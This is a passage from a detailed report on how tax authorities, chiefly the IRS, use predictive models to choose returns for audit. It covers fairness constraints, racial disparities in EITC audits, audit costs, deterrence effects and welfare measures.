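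The $10,000 version had a reported no-change rate of 64.1 percent. This rate is hard to compare with the others because "no change" in the paper's formula depends on the threshold. The rate probably includes audits that found several thousand dollars.

### Vertical equity and the attempt to impose it

Vertical equity means treating people in different circumstances in appropriately different ways. Horizontal equity, the more familiar idea in research on fair algorithms, means treating similar people alike. Income tax reflects vertical equity when it charges higher rates on higher incomes. In audit selection, Black and colleagues look at whether audit rates rise with income and how closely they follow those of the oracle.

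In 2014 the IRS audited people reporting the lowest incomes at a higher rate than almost everyone else reporting up to $1 million. The linear discriminant did not reproduce this pattern, so the cause probably lay elsewhere in the selection process. Excluding people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit from the analysis removed most of the excess.

Whether audit rates should rise with income is debatable. The researchers acknowledge that they did not derive this standard from a full welfare analysis, which would have to include the burden of audits on taxpayers and how audits change behavior. Reported income is also a poor guide to who is rich. The oracle would audit up to 1 percent of people in some groups with zero or middling reported incomes, but when incomes were corrected for what the audits found, nearly all of its audits fell on the top third. Some people who appear poor on an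 ideal audit list are therefore well-off people who have hidden their income.

The researchers first tried to improve vertical equity by keeping the random-forest classifier and adding a fairness rule. They divided taxpayers into ten equal groups by reported income and tested four rules, with these results:

| Rule | What it requires | Revenue | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
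| Demographic parity | The same audit rate in every income group | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal true-positive rates | The same chance of an audit for everyone whose return is wrong, whatever their income | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalized odds | Equal true-positive rates, plus the same chance of an audit for everyone whose return is right | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Monotonicity | An audit rate that never falls as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |

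(The paper's text describes the no-change rate as decreasing under the constraints, but its own table shows these increases.)

There was a mathematical reason to expect equalized odds to help. Take two income groups of equal size, with m₁ and m₂ wrong returns. If the authority audits a share β of the wrong returns and a share α of the correct ones in both groups, the difference in the number of audits is

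A₂ − A₁ = (β − α)(m₂ − m₁)

Suppose a poorer and a richer group of taxpayers each file 1,000 returns, of which 400 are wrong in the poorer group and 600 in the richer one. Auditing 2 percent of the wrong returns and 0.5 percent of the correct ones in each group gives 11 audits in the poorer group and 14 in the richer one. As long as wrong returns are more likely to be audited than correct ones, the group with more errors gets more audits. Because errors rise with income, audit rates should also rise with income.

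Requiring equalized odds or equal true-positive rates moved some audits away from low- and middle-income taxpayers, but still left too few audits of those with the highest incomes and reduced revenue by more than three-quarters. These constraints also failed to equalize the intended rates among the people selected for audit.

The training method applied each rule to all of the model's predictions, while the authority acts only on the top 0.644 percent. Under demographic parity, for instance, the classifier satisfied the rule by flagging 35 to 37 percent of returns in every income group in the training data. But when the researchers took only the highest scores, they selected almost nobody who reported more than about $47,000.

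The constrained models had a smaller training sample, but this does not explain the lost revenue, because an unconstrained random forest trained on a sample of the same size still raised $3.19 billion. Another common technique, adjusting each group's cutoff after training, did not change the audit list, whether the goal was demographic parity or equal true-positive rates. It rarely affects the model's highest-confidence predictions, which are the ones that lead to audits.

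Monotonicity worked differently because the researchers imposed it on the final list. They chose the audits with the highest total likelihood of error, on condition that no income group had a lower audit rate than the group below it. This cost only $50 million, but the list only just met the condition, with the same audit rate for every group from the fourth income decile upwards. Within each group, the researchers still chose the returns most likely to contain an error over those with the largest errors, and the list's overlap with the oracle was just 1 percent.

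Without any fairness rule, the regressor produced audit rates that rose almost steadily with income and resembled the oracle's, and it raised more than three times as much revenue. As in the health-cost case, changing what the model predicted helped more than correcting the output of a model with an unsuitable target.

### The objection about compliant people

The regressor also selects for audit many more people who owe nothing or almost nothing. At 1.125 million audits a year, its no-change rate of 23.3 percent amounts to about 262,000 people, compared with 39,000 for the random-forest classifier. Someone who believes an authority needs strong grounds for suspicion before it audits anyone could reasonably prefer the classifier, because a taxpayer with a 30 percent chance of an error, as with return B, is probably compliant.

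The regressor raises $7.17 billion more, or about $32,000 for each additional no-change audit. That revenue could justify the additional audits, depending on how much they burden the taxpayers audited, which the experiment did not measure.

The choice between regressors also matters. Gradient boosting raised about $20 million less than the random forest, but roughly 37,000 fewer people went through an audit that found nothing. An authority that considered only revenue would choose the random forest and carry out those extra audits for 0.2 percent more revenue.

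Better predictions of amounts can also reduce unnecessary audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate nine years of audit selection. Each year their models chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results only after a delay. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted amounts raised $43.6 million, with 36.5 percent of audits leading to no change in tax, compared with $12.7 million and 53.1 percent when returns were chosen at random. Using the random-forest regressor also raised significantly more than using a linear discriminant, and selected people with higher incomes.

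In that simulation, the methods that found more money generally also had fewer no-change audits. (The rates are not comparable with those of Black and colleagues, because auditing 600 of about 10,000 returns goes much further down the ranking.) This pattern is evidence against the claim that pursuing large amounts must mean auditing more or less blindly. It does not show that a regressor can avoid compliant people as well as a good classifier can, and the earlier results suggest that it cannot.

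High earners are not automatically worth auditing. Henderson and colleagues tried adding points for uncertainty, which moved a return up the list if the model's estimates for it varied widely. This led to more audits of people with high incomes, for whom the prediction errors were larger, but did not raise more revenue.

There are also reasons to care about small errors. If an authority pursues only large amounts, people may learn that they can safely understate their tax by $300. Black and colleagues leave this effect on deterrence to future work. Their main comparison also fixes the number of audits rather than the budget, and the regressor's audits would cost the IRS about six times as much as the random-forest classifier's. When the budget is fixed in dollars, the best return comes almost entirely from lower-income taxpayers.

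### What has happened since

The experiment used returns that are now more than a decade old and an audit rate well above today's. But the IRS has since encountered the same trade-off in its own pilot, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). Around January 2020, the IRS began work on a new model for selecting individual returns. The model is trained on newly filed returns rather than past audits, and it adds up the risk across the lines of a return, on the assumption that noncompliant people tend to understate income or overstate expenses.

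In the pilot, the model would have brought in more tax per hour of auditors' time but would also have had a higher no-change rate. When TIGTA reported, the IRS had not decided whether to use it. The agency treats the no-change rate as a key measure of how well it selects returns, so a model that finds more tax can appear to perform worse. TIGTA suggested adding a prediction of the potential tax to the selection models.

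The IRS has mixed the two objectives in its audits of the EITC and similar credits. According to GAO, the model that scored these returns from 2009 to 2024 predicted only "change" or "no change", so the IRS ranked individual returns by the likelihood of an error. But the officials who decided how many audits of each type to run had in recent years chosen to maximize the dollars that audits protected or assessed.

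In 2024 the IRS replaced that scoring model with one that had identified largely different returns in its pilot. The pilot measured revenue as well as the no-change rate, so according to GAO it captured the extent of noncompliance and not just its presence. GAO recommended that the IRS use more measures of this kind to assess the selection system, and the IRS agreed.

It is harder to say whether newer models have improved selection in practice. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its deployed models outperformed the methods they replaced. In September 2025, GAO was still urging the agency to plan how to evaluate its models for choosing high-income returns.

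*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) suggests a third objective. It ranks classes of taxpayer by how much the tax gap would shrink if the authority audited slightly more of each class. This differs from both likelihood and amount because taxpayers can respond to the audit rate by reporting more. A class with large errors might rank low if more audits would barely change what its members report. The ranking comes from a mathematical model, and an authority would have to estimate taxpayers' responses before using it.

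An authority that predicts the amount of tax owed must also decide which unpaid tax to include. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that this choice affects how often the IRS would audit Black taxpayers.

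## Which unpaid tax counts: wrongly claimed credits or the whole return

Suppose two people wrongly claim the EITC. An aunt claims $6,000 for three children who lived with her for only five months of the year, when the rules require more than six. A roofer earned $90,000 but reports $20,000, which gets him a $4,000 credit and saves him a further $18,000 in tax. A system that ranks returns by wrongly claimed credits puts the aunt first, while one that ranks them by all under-reported tax puts the roofer first, with $22,000 to her $6,000.

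Both systems predict an amount of money, so this choice is separate from whether to predict likelihood or amount. It is easy to miss because an official could describe either system as looking for under-reported tax, which includes excessive claims for refundable credits (those that, like the EITC, can exceed the tax due).

### The racial disparity

The main evidence on this choice comes from a 2025 study by Elzayn and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They had data on about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits, as well as the random audits from 2010 to 2014 that Black and colleagues used.

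The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighborhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method counts somebody with a 60 percent probability as 60 percent Black and 40 percent non-Black, which mixes the two groups and tends to understate the gap. The second fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability, then compares the line's values at 0 and 100 percent. This tends to overstate the gap, because names and addresses are also correlated with poverty, so part of the difference may reflect poverty rather than race.

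The researchers checked that the errors ran in these directions using about 2.5 million tax records matched to North Carolina voter files, in which people had stated their race. The check confirmed the directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of everyone else. Across the two estimates, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

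The finding has held up well. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps in four other tax years, and also when they estimated race from neighborhood alone. GAO reviewed the method and considered it reliable enough to use, but noted that the first-name data came from mortgage records, which could skew the estimates because home ownership differs by race.

The selection software did not use race. An obvious explanation is that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants but only 0.31 percent of other taxpayers. This accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Another 70 to 73 percent comes from differences among the claimants themselves, since the IRS audited 3.00 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of the rest. (These shares depend on how one divides up the gap, and other reasonable methods put the part that arises among claimants anywhere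 from 32 to 83 percent. The 78 percent that GAO quotes comes from a 2023 draft of the study.)

The gap was widest for unmarried men who claimed the credit and had dependents. GAO calculates that Black men in this group were audited at about 14 times the overall rate, compared with about six times for the other men.

The amount of tax under-reported cannot explain the disparity either. Black claimants tended to under-report more than other claimants, but the IRS still audited them more often than others who had under-reported similar amounts.

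### How the IRS chooses among EITC claimants

The Dependent Database (DDb) selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014. Two outside databases help it apply its rules about children. The Federal Case Registry holds child-support orders and custody records, and Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, links newborn children to their parents' Social Security numbers. If either contradicts the taxpayer's claim, DDb flags the return.

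A separate model then scores the flagged returns, and the software sends the highest scorers for audit without an examiner reading them first. This makes it unlikely that anyone treated Black and non-Black claimants with identical returns differently. (For higher earners, where people do more of the choosing, Elzayn and colleagues could not rule that out.)

DDb's stated purpose is to find people who claim refundable credits they do not qualify for. The division that ran it in those years conducted all its audits by letter, which works much better for checking where a child lives than for checking how much cash a roofer took in. GAO had recommended in 2015 that the division define its audit objectives. Even without a written definition, the choice of staff and software largely determined which unpaid tax the division would look for.

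### What happens when the objective changes

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits of EITC claimants to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. They trained two random forests on the same returns, one to predict all under-reported tax and the other to predict only how much each person had wrongly claimed in three refundable credits: the EITC, a child credit and a credit for college costs. They also built an oracle for each objective. Every simulated selector chose 1.45 percent of claimants for audit, the actual rate for 2014.

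| Selector | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average under-reporting found per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | — |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Credit oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total under-reporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total under-reporting oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

(These audit rates by race use the method that tends to understate the gap.)

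A model trained to predict credit overclaims came close to reproducing the actual disparity. The same type of model, trained on the same returns to predict total under-reporting, reversed the disparity and yielded about $4,200 more per audit. Total under-reporting includes credit overclaims, but they made up on average only $2,174 of the $10,164 found per audit with this model, compared with $5,144 of the $5,952 found with the model that predicted overclaims alone.

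About 90 percent of the selected returns had some under-reporting when the model predicted the total, and 89 percent when it predicted credits, so a manager who watched only the no-change rate would barely notice the switch.

The IRS's real formulas are confidential, so the claim that its objective helped cause the disparity is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The simulated credit model produced a gap similar to the one in the IRS's real selection, and the real audits tracked predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total under-reporting.

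If the IRS changed its objective to predicted total under-reporting, it would audit non-Black claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants, a wider gap than the oracle's. Someone who thinks audits should target the largest debts could accept the oracle's gap, but would still have reason to ask why the model's gap is wider.

### Children and business income

The two objectives select returns with different errors. On 80 percent of the returns the credit oracle selected, the taxpayer had claimed a child who did not qualify as a dependent. Only 27 percent of the returns selected by the total under-reporting oracle had this error, while 86 percent under-reported business income.

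In 2014 the largest possible EITC was $6,143, for a taxpayer with three or more children, so a mistake about a child could cost the government no more than that. There is no such limit on the tax lost when people hide income. Some people who claim the credit earn far too much to qualify and appear poor only because they have left most of their business income off the return. The credit objective counts the roofer's $4,000 credit but ignores the other $18,000 he owes, so he ranks lower on the list.

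These mistakes also differ by race. In the random audits, about 27 percent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16 percent of other claimants. Non-Black claimants were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be in the top tenth of those who under-reported business income, and about four times as likely to be in the top hundredth, though the last comparison is based on very few people.

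Elzayn and colleagues did not investigate why errors in claiming children differ by race. They suggest that marriage rates contribute, since a man who lives with his partner and helps to support her child generally cannot claim that child unless the couple marry. Congress wrote that rule, and the IRS cannot change it by choosing different returns to audit.

### How much of the disparity comes from the model

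Even a perfect search for credit errors would have produced an audit rate for Black claimants 1.08 percentage points higher than for other claimants. The actual gap was 1.96 points, so the objective leaves 0.88 points unexplained. The simulated credit model had a gap of 1.75 points. It had the same objective as the perfect search, so the extra 0.67 points came from errors in its predictions.

Some of those errors probably come from missing information in birth records. Fathers' details were missing substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers than for those claimed by non-Black taxpayers, while mothers' details were missing at about the same rate for both groups. DDb is less likely to flag a return when the databases appear to confirm it, so a father who correctly claims his own child can look riskier if his name is missing from the birth record.

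GAO found other weaknesses in the design. Kidlink covers only parents, so it cannot directly confirm a valid claim by a grandparent or an aunt. In 2011 the IRS concluded that the custody registry was not reliable enough for freezing refunds without an audit, but it kept using the registry to choose audits. Some of DDb's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001.

The scoring model that the IRS replaced in 2024 also had an arithmetic flaw. It combined the number of rules a return triggered with the confidence values of those rules, and under some conditions a return scored lower than another even though it triggered all the same rules and others. The same thing can happen with an average. If a return triggers one rule with 90 percent confidence, triggering a second with 60 percent confidence lowers its average from 90 to 75.

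Analysts can correct such faults without changing the objective. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that different inputs could reduce the disparity while detecting nearly as much credit error. But as long as the IRS looks only for credit errors, better predictions would bring its selection closer to that of the credit oracle, which still produces more than half of the actual gap.

### The case for looking at credits first

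The IRS has practical reasons to give wrongly paid credits priority. A 2019 law requires federal agencies to report improper payments, and the IRS has to submit a yearly plan for reducing them, which has included EITC audits. Accounting Today reports that the law's target for four high-risk refundable credits is an improper payment rate below 10 percent, but the rate rose from 21.9 percent in fiscal 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in fiscal 2025. An agency under this pressure will naturally look for credit errors, since the improper payment rate includes the roofer's $4,000 credit but not his $18,000 of unpaid tax.

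According to Elzayn and colleagues, however, the law effectively requires some random audits to measure the rate, but does not directly limit the IRS's freedom to change how many EITC claimants it selects for operational audits. They trace the high rate of EITC audits to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans kept the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement.

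The timing of audits is a stronger argument for the credit objective. The IRS conducts about two-thirds of EITC audits before it pays the refund, so it can keep the money if the claim fails. It has never held the roofer's unpaid tax and may struggle to collect it. The simulations count the adjustments that auditors would recommend, without allowing for appeals or uncollected debts, so they could overstate the advantage of pursuing business income.

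Credit audits are also cheap. Auditing an EITC claimant cost the IRS $369.70 in auditors' time if the claimant had business gross receipts above $25,000, and $23.09 otherwise. (The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* gives an average of five hours per EITC audit, which implies a higher cost than $23.) Part of the saving comes from people who never reply, because letter audits are cheapest when the IRS hears nothing back and disallows the credit for that reason. Between 25 and 36 percent of DDb audits ended without a response in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, and Black taxpayers are less likely to respond.

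The credit objective is also hard to reconcile with the IRS's definition of fairness, which the agency wrote after GAO criticized it for not having one. The definition includes a selection process based on the likelihood of errors "across all areas of potential noncompliance".

### What a change would cost

Switching to total under-reporting would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3 percent to 93 percent. At the costs above, the average cost of an audit would rise from about $33 to about $345. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the additional under-reporting found would still far exceed the additional cost. The averages support this, since the average audit would find about $4,200 more under-reporting and cost about $310 more.

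That comparison assumes that the IRS can pay for the same number of audits. If its budget for EITC audits stayed the same, it could carry out only about a tenth as many. By the same averages, credit audits also find five or six times as much per dollar of auditors' pay, so an authority that ranked tax returns by how much an audit would find relative to its cost might keep many of its credit audits.

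Auditors who check custody papers by mail would need training to examine a business, so money is only part of the difficulty. The IRS could ask by mail for proof of business deductions, and it has said it would study this. Income that a taxpayer never recorded is harder to find that way.

Elzayn and colleagues also ran the simulation with the share of audits going to business returns held at its existing level. Searching for total under-reporting then selected more Black taxpayers than it had without this limit, but the disparity was still smaller than in actual audits or under the algorithms that searched for wrongly claimed credits. An authority could therefore get part of the reduction in disparity without retraining most of its staff.

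### What the IRS did

The IRS began its own research in January 2023, when the first version of the study came out. That May, the commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. He said the agency was evaluating changes to case selection. One of these, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", would have changed the objective of case selection.

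In a second letter, in September, the IRS (2023) confirmed the study's general findings and said it would substantially reduce letter audits of the EITC and three other credits in fiscal 2024. It had already adjusted how the risk score used information about where children live, and its tests suggested that this would raise the return on audits while reducing the disparity. It was also piloting two alternative ways of selecting EITC cases.

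The letter also suggested that dishonest tax preparers may contribute to higher audit rates for low-income people and people of color, because they disproportionately file returns for these groups. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that differences in the use of preparers drove much of the disparity, although using a preparer is different from using a dishonest one.

The planned cut in audits addresses the size of the disparity more than its source. If the IRS audited half as many EITC claimants but ranked them the same way, the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants would shrink from about two percentage points to roughly one. A Black claimant could still be nearly three times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant.

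The IRS told GAO that by April 2024 it had carried out the cut and put a new scoring model into use. Based on its tests, the IRS had predicted that the model would reduce the racial disparity. GAO was more cautious, because a high share of the cases the model selected had ended with no reply or an inadequate one, and Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. The IRS also described two pilots of machine-learning models meant to raise audit revenue while reducing both the disparity and the burden on compliant taxpayers. In May, Werfel said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" EITC audits, Fortune (2024) reported.

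A year later, TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) confirmed that the number of audits had fallen but found that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity. The IRS had no results yet from its changes and had set no measurable goals for them.

Progress on GAO's recommendations was slow too. In 2024 the IRS agreed to all six, including checking its selection system for demographic bias and assessing the reliability of Kidlink and the custody registry. GAO reported that all six were still open in January 2025. At that time the IRS expected to finish reviewing the databases by July 2025 and to have guidance on using its equity research in audit planning by January 2026.

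None of these official documents states that the IRS now ranks EITC claimants by total under-reported tax. Adopting that objective would also be harder than in 2023, because staff losses have since shrunk the agency's audit and collections workforce by about 13 percent, according to CFO Brew. Taxgirl reports that the additional tax proposed after field audits fell by $5 billion between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while the amount from correspondence audits rose in 2025.

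## Return on audit cost and the revenue that audits bring in indirectly

When the authority ranked returns by expected amount, return B, with a 30 percent chance of a $10,000 error, ranked above return A, with a 95 percent chance of a $300 error. That ranking left out the cost of the audits. Suppose A needs a $23 letter audit and B needs $370 of auditors' time, which is about what the IRS spent on audits of EITC claimants without and with substantial business receipts, respectively. For the price of auditing one return like B, the authority can audit 16 like A. Those 16 audits would find $4,560 on average, compared with $3,000 from the audit of B, which puts A back above B.

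| Measure | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tax assessed | $285 | $3,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $23 | $370 |
| Expected net revenue | $262 | $2,630 |
| Expected revenue per dollar of cost | $12.39 | $8.11 |

The last two rows assume that the authority collects all the tax it assesses, but in practice it collects less. Tax assessed is the additional tax the authority decides is due after an audit, and tax collected is what it receives after appeals and unpaid debts. Net revenue is the tax collected minus the cost of the audit, and revenue per dollar is the tax collected divided by that cost. If the authority collected only half of what it assessed on returns like B, revenue per dollar for those returns would fall to about $4.

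Auditing B brings in more net revenue, while auditing A brings in more revenue per dollar spent. Which measure to use depends on what is in short supply. An authority that can carry out a fixed number of audits, whatever their type, gains more from auditing B, while one with a fixed sum of money gains more from auditing A. An authority that could get a bigger budget should audit both, since each audit brings in far more than it costs.

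Revenue per dollar of audit cost is also a poor objective on its own. An authority could maximize it by auditing only the one tax return that yields the most per dollar, so the objective needs to be paired with a budget to spend or a minimum amount to raise.

### A budget in dollars

In their main experiment, Black and colleagues fixed the number of audits at about 1.125 million. In a second version, they fixed the budget at $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent each year on auditors' time from 2010 to 2014. They estimated the cost of auditing each return from the average cost of past operational audits for its income group and type of return. Audits of taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

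The researchers spent the budget in two ways. The naive method ignores cost when ranking and takes the returns with the highest predictions until the money runs out. The revenue-optimal method divides each prediction by the cost of the audit and takes the returns with the highest ratios first.

A simple swap shows why ranking by the ratio is best for revenue. Suppose the audit list includes a return that brings in $8 per dollar of cost and leaves out one that brings in $12. Moving a dollar from the first return to the second adds $4. The authority can keep making swaps like this until nothing off the list has a higher ratio than anything on it, and ranking by the ratio produces that list directly. (Strictly, this requires the authority to be able to audit a fraction of a return, but with a budget of $125 million the difference is tiny.)

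| Method | Naive: revenue | Naive: no-change rate | Revenue-optimal: revenue | Revenue-optimal: no-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | $2.3 billion | 22% | $18.8 billion | 33% |
| Random-forest classifier | $3.7 billion | 4% | $19.0 billion | 29% |
| Random-forest regressor | $2.2 billion | 30% | $21.1 billion | 35% |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | 0% | $41.0 billion | 0% |

Under the naive method, the regressor raises the least because it ranks high earners first, and their audits use up the budget quickly. Under the revenue-optimal method it raises the most, but only 11 percent more than the classifier, compared with more than three times as much when the number of audits was fixed. Audit costs vary so much that dividing by them largely determines the ranking, whichever model made the predictions.

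The revenue-optimal lists consist almost entirely of lower-income taxpayers, even with the regressor, which otherwise favors high earners. This is because a high earner whose audit costs 41 times as much as a letter has to owe 41 times as much, on average, to rank equally with someone audited by letter.

These lists would also be very long. If every audit cost $23, a budget of $125 million would pay for about 5.4 million of them, almost five times as many as in the main experiment. At a no-change rate of 35 percent, about 1.9 million people a year would go through an audit that found nothing.

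The revenue figures are much too high to use as a forecast. The regressor's $21.1 billion is equivalent to $169 for every dollar spent, but the revenue estimates come from full examinations, while the cost estimates come from operational audits, which for low earners are mostly done by letter. A $23 audit by letter would not find everything a full examination does. The cost estimates also omit overheads and time spent on appeals. The result clearly shows how cost can dominate a ranking, but it exaggerates how much an authority could raise by auditing low earners by letter.

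### Why some audits are cheap

An algorithm that ranks returns by revenue per dollar of audit cost treats that cost as given, although the tax authority partly controls it. Black and colleagues point out that audits of low earners are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to conduct them by letter and counts a failure to reply as an error. The IRS audits high earners in person more often.

Staffing reinforces the difference. From 2010 to 2019, the number of IRS examiners who audit by letter fell by 15 percent, while the number who audit in person fell by 25 to 40 percent. An agency that ranks returns by cost could easily make this worse. Because letter audits are cheap, low-income returns would move up the list, the agency would have reason to hire more people to send letters, and it would lose the skills it needs to audit anyone else efficiently.

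The revenue-optimal list resembles the IRS's audits in 2014, which also concentrated on people reporting low incomes. Black and colleagues suggest that tight budgets may help explain those audits. But they could not see the IRS's full selection procedures, so the resemblance does not prove that the IRS was ranking tax returns this way.

With a budget of about $500 million instead of $125 million, the regressor's naive list raised $10.2 billion instead of $2.2 billion. The additional spending therefore raised about $21 per dollar, and the longer list still favored high earners for audit. In the short run, though, a shortage of trained auditors may limit audits more than the budget does.

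### Average and marginal returns

The average return on a group of audits is their total revenue divided by their total cost. The marginal return is the revenue from one more dollar of spending, and it is the measure that matters for deciding where to spend that dollar. Suppose 1,000 audits cost $1 million and raise $5 million, while the next 100 would cost $100,000 and raise only $80,000. The average return is $5 per dollar, but the next 100 audits would return only $0.80 per dollar, so expanding the program would lose money.

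In the main US evidence, marginal audits bring in more revenue per dollar spent than the average audit. If an authority ranks tax returns well, the opposite should hold, because it has already audited the best cases. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) uses the IRS's internal accounts and logs of individual audits to estimate the returns to auditing people who filed for tax years 2010 to 2014. The number of audits fell by 40 percent over that period, which let the researchers examine the audits that the IRS stopped doing. They found that these marginal audits raised about as much as the average audit but cost less because of economies of scale, since an agency that has already paid for its offices and computers can add another audit fairly cheaply.

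The result also implies that the IRS did not cut its least productive audits first, because the lost audits would then have raised less than average. Either it could not tell which audits were least productive, or the cuts depended on other factors, such as which staff happened to leave.

Whether an audit is worth doing can depend on whether the authority uses average or marginal cost. According to figures from Boning and colleagues, the average cost is $564 for a letter audit and $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. Auditing return A would lose $279 if the audit cost $564 but make $262 if it cost $23. The $564 figure is better for judging a whole program of letter audits, which has to cover its overheads. To decide whether to send one more letter, the authority needs the additional cost of that letter, which is probably between $23 and $564.

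Boning and colleagues find that an additional dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. This seems to contradict Black and colleagues' finding that the audits with the best return on cost are almost all of people with low incomes.

Black and colleagues picked the most promising low-income returns and counted what a full examination would find, with auditors' time as the cost. Boning and colleagues measured the revenue from audits the IRS actually carried out and included much fuller costs. The figures from Boning and colleagues are a better guide to how an authority should divide its money between income groups. They are less useful for choosing which individuals to audit, since some low-income returns must be worth far more than the average for their group, and some high-income ones far less.

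### What taxpayers do after an audit

Boning and colleagues' figures include revenue that does not appear in audit records. The file on a closed case shows the adjustment for the audited year, but not whether the taxpayer, or a neighbor who hears about the audit, reports more income the next year. Researchers call the effect on the audited person specific deterrence and the effect on everyone else general deterrence. A model trained on adjustments leaves both effects out of its estimate of an audit's value.

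Measuring specific deterrence requires an estimate of what audited people would have reported without the audit. Boning and colleagues used random audits, because when chance decides who gets audited, later differences between audited and unaudited people are probably due to the audit. They found that specific deterrence produced at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself, and that the effect was fairly similar across the income distribution. If the multiple is exactly three, the $12 return at the top is $3 from the audit and $9 from later years. The $5 return below the median is $1.25 from the audit and $3.75 from later years, so those audits would barely cover their costs without deterrence.

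But random audits are thorough and usually face to face, while most audits of low earners are done by letter. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) studied the two types separately in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*. Their sample was about 380,000 self-employed Americans, and they concentrated on returns for tax year 2014. The IRS audited just over 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by letter.

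The IRS had chosen the audited taxpayers because their returns looked risky, so the researchers could not compare them directly with everyone else. They gave more weight to unaudited taxpayers who resembled the audited ones, until the groups matched on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk scores. They then compared changes in each group's reported tax over time, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups. The method could still miss a change that happened around the time of the audit and does not appear in the IRS's data.

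They also separated early audits, which began before the taxpayer had filed the next year's return, from late ones, which began after it.

| Type of audit | Change in tax reported afterwards |
|---|---|
| Face to face, early | Up 42 percent, or $2,500, on average over two years |
| Face to face, late | Up 21 percent, or $1,600 |
| Letter, early | Down 3 percent, or $71, in the first year and 6 percent, or $127, in the second |
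| Letter, late | Up 26 percent, or $1,294, in the first year after the audit |

The pattern was similar for returns from 2010 to 2013. About half of all letter audits are early, so the drop affects a large part of the program.

Nobody knows why early letters lower compliance. Their impersonal, narrow format doesn't explain it, because late letters have the same format and raise compliance. The researchers also ruled out a difference in the issues that the letters deal with, such as refundable credits. The drop came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and from those with incomes above about $70,000. In laboratory experiments, some people cheat more after an audit because they assume that a second one is unlikely to follow. In one survey, most people who had been through a letter audit said they had not been audited, so many recipients may not realize that the IRS has audited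 them.

Sending early letters later might raise more than replacing them with face-to-face audits. At the average costs above, a late letter brings in $2.29 of additional tax per dollar of cost in a single year. If the $2,500 from an early face-to-face audit is a yearly figure, it comes to $5,000 over two years, or 78 cents per dollar of cost. This comparison leaves out the adjustments themselves and any effects in later years, and the cost figures are not specific to the self-employed. Sending the letters later would also mean that the authority could not check those returns before it pays refunds.

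### Counting what an audit costs the taxpayer

An objective based on revenue ignores the time and money that taxpayers spend on being audited. Economists can include these by using the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which compares what a policy is worth to the people it affects with what it costs the government. For audits, both halves are reversed. Taxpayers would pay to avoid an audit, and the government gains money from it, so

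MVPF = (R + B) / (R − C)

where R is the additional tax the person pays now and later, B is the burden of going through the audit, and C is the authority's cost. The result is the loss to taxpayers for each dollar of net revenue. A lower figure is better, and 1 is the ideal, provided that the audits raise more than they cost.

Leaving out deterrence, whether return A or return B is the better one to audit depends on the burden an audit places on the taxpayer, which tax authorities rarely measure. If that burden is half of what the authority spends on the audit, A's score of 1.13 is slightly better than B's 1.21, since lower is better. If the burden is instead worth $100 in time and worry for every taxpayer, A scores 1.47 and B scores 1.18, so B is better.

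Boning and colleagues used the MVPF to compare audits with other ways of raising money, and found that audits raise it at a lower welfare cost. Lacoste and Farooq (2024), in *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning*, use it to choose whom to audit. Their data are Pakistan's individual tax returns from 2012 to 2020, which cover about 2.8 million people. In an earlier three-year program of random audits, 80 percent of the Pakistani firms audited were evading tax. When evasion is this common, a model that predicts the likelihood of evasion is little help in choosing whom to audit.

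Pakistan chose its 2016 audits entirely at random. Lacoste and Farooq used those audits to train a causal forest, which is related to the random forest. It estimates how much an audit changes each person's tax payments instead of predicting the payments themselves. They applied it to the following year's returns and used a computer to search for better audit lists.

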